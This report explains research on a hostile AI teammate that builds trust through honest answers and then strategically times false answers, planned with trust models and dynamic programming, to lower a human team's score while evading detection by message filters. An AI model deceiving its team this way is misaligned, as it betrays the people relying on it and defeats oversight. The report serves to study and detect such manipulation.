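# How a hostile AI teammate can manipulate the way a human-AI team divides influence

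## What does it mean to manipulate how a team divides its influence?

A human-AI team consists of two or more people and at least one AI system that contribute answers to a joint decision, such as doctors who read a scan alongside a diagnostic program, or three colleagues who ask a chatbot for its view before they commit to theirs. Because members often disagree, the team has to settle, openly or not, how much each answer counts. This is called influence allocation. Each person divides a total weight of one among all the members, including themselves and the AI, based on appraisals, which are the person's current estimates of how reliable each teammate is.

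People appraise their teammates largely by track record, and a hostile AI system can exploit this. It can answer correctly for a while to gain influence, then answer wrongly when its influence is high. A manipulative assistant times both its correct and its wrong answers according to how much its teammates rely on it and which of them happen to be wrong in the same round. An ordinary unreliable assistant also makes errors, but they don't depend on either of these things.

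Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tried this on 75 university students in 25 teams of three. Each team answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that turned hostile partway through. Most of the quantitative evidence about this attack on teams comes from that experiment, which this report calls the trivia study. *Learning to Lie* appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, with a new subtitle and a revised abstract.

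### Where the influence matrix comes from

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot published a model in which each member of a group holds a numerical opinion and at every step replaces it with a weighted average of everybody's opinions. The weights form an influence matrix, with one row for each person who gives weight and one column for each member who receives it. No entry is negative and each row sums to one. *Opinion Dynamics and Social Power Evolution* (2017) and the rest of this literature call such a matrix row-stochastic. Suppose three people estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 40, and the first gives herself a weight of 0.5, the second person 0.3 and the third 0.2. Her next estimate is 5 + 6 + 8 = 19.

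Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness in 1990. Tian, Fontan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks*, give the model in matrix form. Written out for a single member i, it reads:

yᵢ(k+1) = aᵢ · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(k) + (1 − aᵢ) · yᵢ(0)

Here yᵢ(k) is member i's opinion at step k, Wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j, and aᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, is i's susceptibility to the others. If aᵢ = 1 for everyone, the formula is DeGroot's. If aᵢ = 0.5, the woman in the example moves only half as far from her first estimate, to 14.5.

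The model also yields a measure of each member's social power, which Tian and colleagues define as the relative control that the member's initial opinion has over everyone's final opinions. Computing it requires the whole matrix, because influence also travels through intermediaries. Someone hardly anyone listens to may still influence the one member everyone listens to. The trivia study keeps the matrix but drops the repeated averaging. Each student divides the weight once per round, and the game converts the weights directly into points, so the AI's power over the score is the average of its column.

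Neither of the two models contains a right answer, so they show whether opinions converge but not how people learn who was correct. To cover that, the trivia study draws on transactive memory, a team's shared knowledge of who knows what. *Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1987) presented the idea as an analysis of the "group mind". In a later paper, Wegner compared such groups with networked computers and listed what a group's memory needs to be effective. Members must learn who knows what, which he calls directory updating and which a hostile assistant targets. They must also assign new information to the right person and plan how to find it again.

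*Dynamic Models of Appraisal Networks Explaining Collective Learning* (Mei, Friedkin and colleagues, 2016) gave the directory a mathematical form and, according to *Assign and Appraise* (2020), was the first to do so with networks of appraisals. Its appraisal matrix holds each member's view of each other member's skill, and a separate influence matrix holds the weight each member gives to each other member's opinion. Members do tasks, compare their own performance with that of the teammates they can observe, and revise their appraisals. Mei and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on who initially appraises whom and who observes whom, the appraisals converge on the members' true relative skills, so a team can learn who is good by working together and watching the results.

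The proof assumes that every member has a fixed skill and that performance rises with skill, which seems a safe assumption for a human team. Under that assumption, a track record is evidence about the next task. A hostile assistant violates it because its program sets the assistant's error rate separately in each round. After ten rounds of good answers, the directory entry "the AI usually gets these right" is a correct summary of the past but doesn't help the team predict round eleven. The whole team may also agree on that entry. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* distinguishes the accuracy of a transactive memory system, meaning how correct members' perceptions of each other's expertise are, from its sharedness, meaning how similar those perceptions are. The attack can ruin accuracy and leave sharedness intact, so three people who compare their views of the AI learn very little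 from finding that they agree.

### The trivia study, round by round

The students took part in person but discussed the questions by typed chat, under names such as Blue Tiger and DarkOrange Owl. Each game had 25 rounds of four phases. The team first chose a difficulty level (easy, medium or hard). Each student then answered the multiple-choice question alone and reported how confident they were. In the third phase, the students saw the AI's answer, discussed the options, and divided their influence points among the three of them and the AI. Finally, they saw the correct answer and their score.

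The instructions told the students to form their own opinion of the AI and did not mention that it would turn hostile. In rounds 1 to 10, the honest rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. In rounds 11 to 25, the hostile rounds, it tried to lower the team's score.

The students lock in their own answers before they see the AI's, so the AI cannot make any of them answer the question wrongly. It can only affect how many points go to each existing answer, including its own. Any damage in the study therefore comes from misplaced points and the AI's own wrong answers. These effects are harder to separate in most real decisions, because people usually look at the assistant's suggestion while they are still making up their minds.

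The questions were hard enough for the AI to stand out. In the 375 rounds that Musaffar and colleagues break down by difficulty, teams picked hard questions about half the time. Average accuracy ranged from 63% on easy questions to 35% on hard ones, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. An assistant that is right three times in four was probably the best player in most teams during the honest rounds, and students who gave it a lot of weight were judging its record correctly. It is less clear why teams chose so many hard questions. Papernotes' *Learning to Lie*, an online summary of the conference version, reports that harder questions earned higher scores, but the scoring formula in the preprint does not include difficulty.

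One chat log that Musaffar and colleagues reproduce illustrates how weight moves in practice. It comes from a fourth round, when the AI was still honest. The AI had been right in all three earlier rounds, and none of the students had. Two students had answered Berkshire; the third student and the AI had answered Hertfordshire. By the end of a short and mostly joking exchange, one of the Berkshire students was leaning towards Hertfordshire, and the other guessed Hertfordshire too, "only because AI" had picked it. The student who had chosen Hertfordshire from the start went from 2 to 4 on a seven-point confidence scale. The AI had contributed only the number of an option. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), a follow-up on the same games, states explicitly that the AI sent no chat messages in any round.

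### The score, and what one answer is worth

The team's score for a round is the total weight that the students placed on members who turned out to be right:

Score = 1ᵀAp

The influence matrix A has three rows and four columns, because the AI receives weight but gives none. The vector p has one entry for each of the four members, which is 1 if that member was right and 0 if not. Multiplying A by p gives the weight each student placed on correct answers, and 1ᵀ (a row of three ones) adds up the three results. A round is therefore worth between 0 and 3 points.

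In a hypothetical round, every student gives the AI 0.4 and each human, including themselves, 0.2. Only student 1 has the right answer.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from student 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weight from student 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weight from student 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Right (1) or wrong (0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 0 |

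If the AI is also right, each student has placed 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 on correct answers, and the team scores 1.8. If the AI is wrong, each student has placed only 0.2 on a correct answer, and the team scores 0.6.

The difference, 1.2 points, is the sum of the AI's column. It would be the same if two of the students were right, or none, as long as the weights stayed as they are. Timing helps the attacker only because the weights change. If they were frozen for the whole game, five wrong answers would lose the team 6 points whichever rounds they fell in. Suppose the AI has made some conspicuous mistakes, and each student now gives it 0.1 and each human 0.3. With one student right, the team scores 1.2 if the AI is right and 0.9 if it is wrong, so a wrong answer does a quarter of the damage it did before. An attacker with rounds still to play would rather be right when it holds little weight, which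 gives up little damage and may win some weight back, and wrong when it holds a lot. How well this works depends on how fast people take weight away after a failure and return it after a success.

The weights also depend on the answers given in each round, since the students see all four before they divide their points. Three students who agree can easily overrule an AI that contradicts them. It is harder to overrule the AI when it sides with one of the students in a split round, where at least one person is right and at least one is wrong.

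Musaffar and colleagues say that the scoring scheme encourages accurate appraisal of teammates. I would make a weaker claim about the exact size of the weights, because the score is linear in them. Suppose a student thinks that one option has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. Putting everything on the first option earns 0.6 on average, while a 60–40 split earns 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The rule therefore rewards finding the most likely answer and putting every point on it. Students who spread their points in proportion to their trust give up some expected score for a steadier one, so the entries of A reflect appetite for risk as well as appraisal. They also reflect what a student happens to know about English counties. And when two members choose the same option, the split of weight between them doesn't affect the score, so students have no incentive to make that split accurate.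 This doesn't change the arithmetic of the attack, but it does mean that a weight of 0.4 on the AI is a bet on this round's answer and only indirectly shows how much someone trusts the AI.

### What the attacker sees, controls and aims at

In security research, a threat model describes an attacker's knowledge, powers and goal. In the trivia study, the attacker is a program that picks the AI's answer. It has the correct answer to every question and each member's record of right and wrong answers so far. Because the students answer first, it also has their answers for the current round. It does not use the points that the students assign. Musaffar and colleagues note that it bases its decisions only on past correctness, so it has to use a model of how people form appraisals to predict how much weight it holds.

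The AI's only power is to choose which option to display each round. It cannot change the questions, the feedback, the scoring or anyone else's answer. To keep the computation small, the designers made the AI answer correctly whenever all the students are right and incorrectly whenever all of them are wrong. It therefore has a decision to make only when some students are right and others are wrong. In those rounds, it decides whether to give a wrong answer by simulating the consequences for later rounds. If it does give one, it copies the student with the best record so far, provided that this student is wrong in the current round.

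The attacker's goal is a low team score over the rest of the game. Trust is useful to it only as a means to that end, so it loses nothing if its reputation is ruined by the time the game ends. Its initial trust came from ten honest rounds at a fixed accuracy, which the experimenters imposed because they needed a baseline. The study therefore tests how an attacker uses up and maintains a reputation more than how it would build one from nothing.

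This attacker has advantages that a real one may lack. It knows the right answer for certain and sees everyone else's answer before committing to its own. Immediate feedback helps the students by exposing every wrong answer within the round, but it also confirms every right one, which lets the AI earn weight more quickly. Musaffar and colleagues concede that their method needs accurate information about performance, which real tasks often provide late or ambiguously, and they believe that such limits make the attack largely ineffective in real-world scenarios. They may be too optimistic, because slow feedback would hinder this particular program but also slow down the people trying to catch it.

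Most research on attacks in AI concerns tampering with a model's input to fool the model, such as altering a medical image so that a classifier misreads it. In the trivia study, the model does what its designers built it to do, and the people are misled. The first kind of attack can lead to the second. In their follow-up on detection, Musaffar and colleagues list data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) among the ways an outsider could turn a helpful assistant into a harmful one. Once hostile, the assistant can manipulate how the team divides its influence.

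The attack also differs from persuasion because the AI in the trivia study makes no arguments, claims no expertise and gives no explanations. It can only choose when to be right and when to be wrong. A filter that scans an assistant's messages for deceptive language would find nothing, because the deception lies in the pattern of answers across rounds, and each wrong answer alone looks like an honest mistake by a system that everyone expects to err sometimes. Silence presumably also limits the attacker, since an assistant that could talk might apologise for an error or blame the question, and so keep influence that this one loses.

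*Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) provides a precedent from advisers who compete for an audience. A strategic adviser gained more influence over human participants than an honest one, and communicating pairs and majority groups followed the strategic adviser just as individuals did. The paper's game-theoretic analysis found that disinformation benefits advisers when others ignore them. In the trivia game, the calculation gives the opposite result, since an ignored AI with many rounds left does better to tell the truth. The advisers also have a different goal from the hostile teammate, because they want influence for its own sake and the teammate wants it only to use it to harm the team.

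## How do people change the weight they give each teammate?

The attacker in the trivia study doesn't use the points that the students assign, so it needs a model to predict them. Musaffar and colleagues built two. One is a cognitive model, a formula from trust research that turns counts of successes and failures into appraisals. The other is a small neural network trained on recorded games. Each predicts an influence matrix, which the attacker's planning program uses to compare a true answer with a false one.

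### Trust as a tally of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020) developed the formula in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming* to predict one person's trust in one robot without constantly asking the person. They treat trust as a number between 0 (none) and 1 (complete) that follows a Beta distribution, a standard probability curve for quantities in that range. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve, and its mean is α / (α + β). Each success by the robot adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. These increments are the person's sensitivities to success and failure.

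The trivia study's preprint starts α and β at 1. After n_s successes and n_f failures, this gives:

trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f)

mean trust = (1 + w_s n_s) / (2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f)

Suppose a student has w_s = 1 and w_f = 2, and her mean trust in the AI is 0.5 before the first round. After 8 successes and 2 failures, α is 9 and β is 5, so her mean trust is 9/14, or 0.64. Another success would raise it to 10/15, or 0.67, and another failure would lower it to 9/16, or 0.56. The failure would change her trust more than three times as much as the success would, even though w_f is only twice w_s. The rest of the gap arises because 0.64 is farther from 0 than from 1.

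The formula also makes trust settle down. Suppose the record is four times as long, with 32 successes and 8 failures. Mean trust is then 0.66, and one more failure takes away less than 0.03, compared with 0.08 before. After the short record, three failures in a row push trust below one half; after the long record it takes nine. Guo and Yang wanted this property because earlier experiments had found that people's trust stabilises as they keep working with the same machine. They show that if the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, trust approaches

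r w_s / (r w_s + (1 − r) w_f)

For the student above and the honest AI with r = 0.75, the limit is 0.6. No matter how long the AI keeps up its record, she still trusts the AI less than that record warrants.

Like Mei and colleagues, Guo and Yang assume that skill is fixed, because they treat r as constant, and they list this assumption among their model's limitations. If people average over the whole past, as in the formula, a long honest period protects a hostile assistant when it starts to give false answers. That period protects it much less if people attend mostly to recent rounds.

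The evidence for the original model comes from 39 people who steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking images for threats. The drones flagged threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's root mean square error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models adapted to use the same information. But it relied on each person's first ten trust reports and one more every ten trials after that. When the later reports came only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

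For most participants, failures weighed more than successes. Participants also tended to start with a favorable view of the drones, with a higher α than β. The formula did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted people into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust moved roughly as the formula predicts, "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost all the time. An attacker would gain very little trust from a disbeliever by giving correct answers.

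### From one robot to a whole team

The original formula covers one robot, but each student in the trivia game divides her points among four members. Musaffar and colleagues therefore apply the formula to every member and divide each result by the sum. They also say they allow different sensitivities for human teammates and for the AI, which makes sense if people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than an AI's. The equations in their appendix don't quite match this description, because the sensitivities depend on who is judging, not on whether the teammate being judged is a human or the AI. In the model, a student who punishes the AI's errors harshly must therefore punish her own just as harshly.

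Dividing by the sum makes the AI's weight depend on everybody else's record too, unlike in the one-robot model. The table below is a made-up example in which all the students have w_s = 1 and w_f = 2. The last two columns show how the weights change after one more round.

| Member | Record after 10 rounds | Mean trust | Weight | Weight if the AI and student 1 are wrong and the others right | Weight if all four are wrong |
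|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 8 right, 2 wrong | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Student 1 | 5 right, 5 wrong | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Student 2 | 4 right, 6 wrong | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Student 3 | 3 right, 7 wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

When the whole team is wrong, the AI loses almost no weight, because trust in every teammate falls together and the shares hardly change. In a split round, the AI does lose weight for its error, but in this example it still keeps 0.39, by far the largest share.

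In the trivia study's cognitive model, the normalised formula also merges two matrices that Mei and colleagues kept separate, by rescaling the appraisal matrix to get the influence matrix. This keeps the number of unknowns small, which matters because the attacker estimates them after round 10, with only ten rounds of data from three students. It uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed data most probable.

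The model also fixes the starting values at 1, so every member, human or AI, begins at a trust of 0.5. This may be the more damaging simplification. Guo and Yang had estimated the starting values from data and found that people began with a favourable view of the drones. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that their students may have arrived with a high opinion of the AI because they had used systems such as ChatGPT, but the formula in their preprint cannot represent that opinion.

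### A small network instead of a formula

The machine-learned model makes no assumption about how successes and failures combine. It is a multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, with three hidden layers of 16 units each. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces a negative result with zero. The final layer outputs twelve numbers, one for each entry of the 3×4 influence matrix. The preprint describes no step that forces each row to sum to one, so the network apparently has to learn this from the examples.

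The network's inputs are the round number, whether each of the four members is right in the current round, and each member's average accuracy over the previous five rounds. If that makes nine numbers, the network has about 900 adjustable weights, which is tiny for modern AI but many more than a formula with two sensitivities per person.

The second input, correctness, looks odd because the students don't know who is right when they divide their points. Musaffar and colleagues use it as a stand-in for confidence, since someone who knows the answer will usually be surer of it, and the others may notice. Research on human teams gives a reason to include confidence in the model. One example is the 2020 paper *Expertise and confidence explain how social influence evolves along intellective tasks* (tasks that have a demonstrably correct answer), by Askarisichani and colleagues, some of whom also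 worked on the trivia study. The cognitive model includes only expertise, in the form of a track record, while the network gets rough measures of both expertise and confidence. The network doesn't use the confidence ratings that the students gave in every round, presumably because the attacker would then have to simulate future ratings as well as future answers.

Musaffar and colleagues trained the network by adjusting its weights to reduce the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and observed entries of the matrix. If the network predicts 0.4 and the student gives 0.6, the squared difference is 0.04. Doubling the difference to 0.4 quadruples its square to 0.16. When students in similar situations behave very differently, predicting their average minimises this error, so the network is better suited to predicting what students typically do than what a particular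 student will do on a hunch.

If player 1 happened to be the strongest in several of the recorded teams, the network could learn to favour whoever was player 1 in the next team. To prevent this, Musaffar and colleagues presented every game in the training data in all six possible orders of the three students, with the AI always in its own place. The network can therefore treat the AI differently from people, but the training data gives it no basis for favouring one student's position over another. The six copies of a game contain no new behaviour, so the evidence still comes from the original number of teams.

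They withheld one team at a time, trained on the others and predicted the withheld team's matrices. This is stricter than withholding random rounds, because every round of a game involves the same three people, and a model that had seen most of a game could do well on the rest just by memorizing those people's habits. The leave-one-team-out test measures how well the model predicts a team it has never seen, which is what an attacker needs to do.

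### How well the models predict the students' points

Musaffar and colleagues compared both models with a simple baseline that gives every member a weight of 0.25 in every round. They measured the team's cumulative score over the game and the mean squared error of the influence matrix. In the preprint, the network performed best on both measures. The cognitive model did slightly better than the baseline on the score but had a higher error on the matrix.

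This split in the results can occur because the score depends only on the total weight given to members who were right. Suppose a student gives the three humans 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and the AI 0.4, and only the AI is right. A model that predicts 0, 0.3 and 0.3 for the humans and 0.4 for the AI gets her contribution to the score exactly right but all three human weights wrong. Equal weights would miss her contribution by 0.15, but their squared errors over the four entries add up to 0.17, against 0.38 for the model. Over a whole game, overestimates of the score in some rounds can also cancel underestimates in others. Errors in the matrix don't cancel, and an extreme wrong guess adds more to the matrix error than a wrong guess close to equal weights.

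Musaffar and colleagues suspect that the cognitive model predicted the matrix so poorly because it leaves out biases that make people's trust more complicated than a tally of past results. A simpler explanation is that the students' points were bets on the current question more than reports of trust. A student who is certain of the answer may put all their points on it even if the AI has been right nine times out of ten, and a formula that contains only past results cannot predict that.

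The network can partly predict it, because its inputs include which members are correct in the current round. This gives it a large advantage on the score in particular, since only those members' weights count. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a neural network extracts more information from a track record than the formula does. To test that, both models would need the same inputs.

In the preprint, Musaffar and colleagues also varied the number of past rounds available to each model from 0 to 24 and found that the errors changed little. They had chosen five rounds partly because human working memory is limited and partly to save computing time, and they took this result as evidence that the choice was harmless. But with zero rounds of history, the cognitive model leaves every member at Beta(1, 1), which makes it equivalent to the equal-weights model. If its error is about the same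 with and without history, then in this form it gained almost nothing from the track record, which is consistent with its failure to beat equal weights on the matrix.

The network with a window of zero still receives the current round's correctness and the round number, and its predictions may depend mostly on these. Because the AI turned hostile after round 10 in every game, a network could learn from the round number that students give the AI fewer points late in the game, without learning anything about how they respond to errors. Testing the network on a team left out of training wouldn't reveal this, because that team's AI turned hostile at the same point. Testing it on a game in which the AI turned hostile in round 5, or never, would reveal it. Musaffar and colleagues report that the network followed the trend in the AI's points under both kinds of attack, with a slight bias, but those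 attacks also began in round 11.

The students clearly gave the AI less weight as its failures mounted, so people don't ignore track records. The insensitivity to window length means only that past results add little to the prediction of a single round's points once other information is available. It also doesn't show whether people remember five rounds or twenty, because the AI's recent record and full record look much alike while it stays at 75%. They differ only after the switch, when a five-round average can fall to zero within five rounds while the full record still includes ten mostly good ones.

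### The revised formula in the conference version

In the abstract of their 2026 conference paper, Musaffar and colleagues still report that the network is the most accurate, but they now add that the cognitive model "does not lag too far behind". According to Papernotes' online summary of the paper, the cognitive model now beats equal weights on matrix error, the measure on which it lost in the preprint. The summary still describes 25 teams, 12 facing one attacker and 13 the other, so the improvement seems to come from a change to the model and not from new games.

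According to the summary, the conference version replaces the random draw from a Beta distribution with its mean and gives trust in member j after k rounds as

t = (α + n) / (β + n) + w_f (k − n)

where n is the number of times j has been right and k − n is the number of failures. This can't be correct as printed if w_f is positive, because failures would then increase trust. With α = 1, β = 2 and w_f = 2, a record of 8 successes and 2 failures gives 0.9 + 4 = 4.9, on a scale that stops at 1. A negative w_f would at least make trust fall after a failure, but enough failures would push it below zero. More likely the last term has slipped out of the denominator, and the formula should be

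t = (α + n) / (β + n + w_f (k − n))

With the same numbers, this gives 9/14, or about 0.64, as in the earlier example. It is Guo and Yang's mean trust with w_s set to 1 and the starting values left open. Here, though, β stands for the sum of the two starting values.

On that reading, the important change is that trust before any rounds, α/β, no longer has to be 0.5. If α = 3 and β = 4, the AI starts at 0.75, about where a student who already relies on chatbots might put it. Larger values with the same ratio would make the first impression slower to change. With α = 30 and β = 40, the AI also starts at 0.75, but a single failure lowers trust only to 0.71, compared with 0.5 for the smaller pair. The revised model can therefore represent both a prior opinion and how firmly someone holds it, which the preprint's version fixed in advance. This could well explain the better fit, although the summary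 doesn't isolate the effect. Because the summary describes the winning network as one that uses current performance, the caveat about unequal inputs probably still applies.

### Difficulty, agreement and talk

The students gave the AI fewer points on easy questions and more on hard ones, but neither model takes difficulty into account. Musaffar and colleagues believe they are the first to observe this pattern in teams. They connect it to a 2021 paper by Bogert, Schecter and Watson, which found that people rely more on algorithms than on other people's opinions as a task gets harder.

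The paper describes students' greater reliance on the AI for hard questions as over-reliance, which seems too harsh for the honest rounds. In those rounds, students averaged 55% accuracy on easy questions and 36% on hard ones, while the AI's accuracy was fixed at 75% overall. If the AI was about equally accurate at every level, its lead over the average player was roughly twice as large on hard questions, and students were right to rely on it more. The same habit becomes harmful once the AI is hostile, because students are least able to catch a false answer on hard questions. The comparison between difficulty levels is also limited because teams chose their own difficulty, so a team that already trusted the AI may have picked harder questions for that reason, and because the data cover the equivalent of only 15 full games.

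The effect of a failure may also depend on how difficult the question was. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that students lose a lot of trust in an AI that gets an easy question wrong, and that this is one reason the students revised their view of the AI faster than their view of one another. The cognitive model adds the same w_f for every failure, whether the question was easy or hard. A refined version could make the sensitivity depend on difficulty, but that would mean estimating more parameters from the same ten rounds.

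A tally also misses the influence of agreement. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied 23 expert quiz players working with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. The players failed to use a correct AI suggestion (under-reliance) in 3.7% of opportunities and followed a misleading one in 1.5%. But under-reliance reached 60.7% when an AI suggestion agreed with a player's wrong first answer, which the paper attributes to confirmation bias. In the trivia study, a student whose wrong answer matches the AI's may likewise give the AI weight for reasons that have little to do with its record. The network can capture agreement only partly, because two members who are both right must have chosen the same option, but two who are both wrong may have chosen different ones.

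One person's view of the AI could also spread to the others through conversation. In *Enabling Team of Teams*, Guo, Yang and Shi extended trust modelling to groups of several people and several robots, with two types of experience that a person can have of a robot and a mechanism for trust to spread through the team. The trivia study's models have no such mechanism. All three students saw the same results from the AI, so a tally gives them the same evidence about it, and any difference between their rows has to come from their individual sensitivities or, in the network, their accuracy. If one student talks the others out of trusting the AI, all three rows change at once, but neither model receives her messages as input.

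## How does the attacker decide when to lie?

A lie in a split round immediately loses the team points, but it also lowers the weight the students will give the AI later, so later lies do less harm. Musaffar and colleagues treat the choice of whether to lie as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a problem in which each action brings an immediate payoff and also changes the situation for the next action.

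### The decision process

The state of the process consists of records of how often each of the four members has been right and who is right in the current round. The attacker with the cognitive model keeps records of the whole game, while the attacker with the network keeps only the last five rounds. The attacker calculates trust from these records with one of its two models, so trust is not part of the state.

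The attacker has two possible actions, giving a right answer or a wrong one. After each action, a transition rule updates the records. For future rounds, the rule also uses the students' accuracy to predict which of them will be right. A reward then measures how well the round went for the attacker. Unlike many decision processes, this one does not discount later rewards, so a point of damage in round 25 counts as much as one in round 11.

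In a "Markov" process, the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. This is nearly true of the trivia game, because the AI's answers cannot influence what the students answer within a round. The AI's answers could influence how hard a question the team picks next, and so how often the students are right, but this hardly happened. Teams picked hard questions in 47% of the honest rounds and 49% of the hostile ones.

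To find the best action, the attacker uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the game. It first finds the best action for every state that could arise in the last round. With those values it can find the best action in the round before, and so on back to the present:

V_k(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + expected V_{k+1}(s′) ]

Here V_k(s) is the most reward the attacker can expect from round k onwards if the records are s, R(s, a) is the reward for action a in this round, and s′ is the updated records. The method saves computation because many histories lead to the same records. The cognitive model uses only the total numbers of right and wrong answers, and over ten rounds an AI can produce 1,024 sequences of answers but only eleven totals.

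In each round, the program compares the total expected reward of a truth with that of a lie and displays the better one. In this design, the AI learns a model of the students from data and uses it to calculate these rewards. It does not practise on live teams, although the term "reinforcement learning" might suggest that it does.

With the cognitive model, the planner looks ahead to the end of the game. With the network, it looks only five rounds ahead, because a longer search took too much computing. This limit probably makes little difference to the attack's success as predicted by the network, because an answer drops out of the network's five-round averages after five more rounds and then stops affecting its predictions directly. If real students distrust the AI for longer than that after a wrong answer, the network misses that too.

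### The two rewards

With the cognitive model, the reward for a round is the score the team would have had without the AI, minus the score it is expected to have with it:

R = 1ᵀ(Â − A)p

The matrix Â is the influence matrix with the AI removed. The program computes it by setting the AI's column to zero and rescaling each row to sum to one. For example, if a student gives the AI a weight of 0.4 and the three humans 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the AI's weight becomes 0 and the humans' weights become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17.

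With the network, the reward is simply the predicted score with a minus sign:

R = −1ᵀAp

Under the cognitive model, these goals rank all plans identically. The ratio between two humans' weights depends only on their own records. The AI's record affects their weights only by changing the total that everyone's trust is divided by, and removing the AI's column cancels that effect. Â is therefore the same whether the AI has lied ten times or never. The students' answers are also the same, because the planner assumes that the AI does not affect them. The score without the AI therefore adds the same amount to every plan's total, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

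Musaffar and colleagues say that they could not use the network to compute a score that excludes the AI because the network is hard to interpret. The arithmetic would have been just as easy, since they could have deleted the AI's column from the network's output and rescaled the rows, but the result would have been hard to justify. The network may predict that students shift weight from one human to another after the AI makes a mistake, so the score could still depend on what the AI had done.

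The cognitive attacker's reward also has an extra term, which can break the equivalence. To compensate for the cognitive model's performance, Musaffar and colleagues added a weight that follows an S-shaped curve and "penalizes the ratio of correct and incorrect answers". It is unclear from the description whether this discourages frequent lies or frequent truths. Either way, the attacker may not choose the plan with the greatest predicted damage. An online summary of their conference paper gives the reward without this term.

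The two attackers therefore differ in their planning horizon, their reward, and their model of the students. If one does more damage, its better predictions are only one possible reason.

### When is a correct answer worth its cost?

Suppose every student gives the AI a weight of w and splits the rest equally among the three humans. If h students are right, the team scores (1 − w)h when the AI lies and 3w more when it tells the truth. Without the AI, the team would score h. The first reward, leaving out the penalty, then takes these values:

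| Students who are right | Reward for a truth | Reward for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3w |
| 2 | −w | 2w |
| 1 | −2w | w |
| 0 | −3w | 0 |

In every row, a lie gains the attacker 3w over the truth. An attacker that cared only about the current round would always lie.

An example with invented numbers shows how telling the truth can benefit the attacker. In each of two split rounds, two students are right. The AI starts with a weight of 0.2, which rises to 0.45 after it tells the truth and falls to 0.05 after it lies.

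| Plan | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, then lie | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Lie, then lie | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Lie, then truth | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Truth, then truth | −0.2 | −0.45 | −0.65 |

Telling the truth first is best for the attacker, even though it helps the team in the first round. The plans rank in the same order under the second reward. Without the AI, the team would score 4 points over the two rounds. With the AI, it scores 3.3 under the first plan and 3.5 under the second.

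In general, if the attacker will lie in the second round anyway, it should tell the truth in the first only if

h(w_T − w_L) > 3w

where w_T and w_L are the AI's weights after a truth and after a lie, and h is the number of students who will be right in the second round. In the example, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 is more than 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If only one student were going to be right in the second round, the left side would be 0.4 and the attacker should lie at once. It should also lie at once if it may not get another chance. Suppose the second round either goes as in the example or is unanimous, in which case the AI goes along with the students and does no damage. The truth then pays only if the chance of a split round is above 75%.

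The right side of the condition grows with w, so an AI with a lot of influence has more to gain from lying immediately. In the last round, the AI has no later influence to protect, so the left side is zero and lying is the better choice whenever the AI has any weight. This fits the follow-up on detection by Musaffar and colleagues, where they say that the AI lied more aggressively towards the end because it had less to lose if people stopped trusting it.

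The example exaggerates how fast influence moves. The AI in the earlier table on the cognitive model had been right in 8 of 10 rounds and held a weight of 0.43. If trust in the students stays fixed, one truth raises that weight to only 0.44, and one lie lowers it to 0.40. If all 15 hostile rounds are split, with two students right each time, the attacker gains about 8.7 points by lying in every round and about 8.3 by telling the truth once and then lying fourteen times. By telling the truth first, the attacker loses 1.3 points at the start and recovers only about 0.8 over the rest of the game.

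Under the tally formula, a long honest record can make tactical truths not worth telling, because each new answer changes little. The network may allow larger swings, since one answer makes up a fifth of a five-round average. But it could also lead the planner to lie too often. If the network has learned that students give the AI fewer points late in the game regardless of what it does, it will underestimate how many points a lie loses the AI.

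The data suggest that the AI usually lied when the students were split between right and wrong answers. In their follow-up, Musaffar and colleagues count attacks in 260 of the 375 hostile rounds, but it isn't clear whether that total includes rounds in which everyone was wrong and the AI went along. If the students' answers were independent of one another, their accuracy at each difficulty level gives a rough estimate of 258 split rounds, 74 all wrong and 43 all right. If the 260 attacks include the all-wrong rounds, the AI lied in roughly 70% of split rounds. If they don't, it lied in practically all of them.

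### How much does good timing add in a longer game?

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact mathematical treatment of a simpler version of the problem. It replaces the students with a fixed formula that weights and combines the forecasts of two experts. One expert is honest and right with probability μ. The other knows the right answer and tries to make the combined forecast as bad as possible. After each round, the formula multiplies the weight of any expert who was wrong by a number ε between 0 and 1, and rescales the weights to sum to one.

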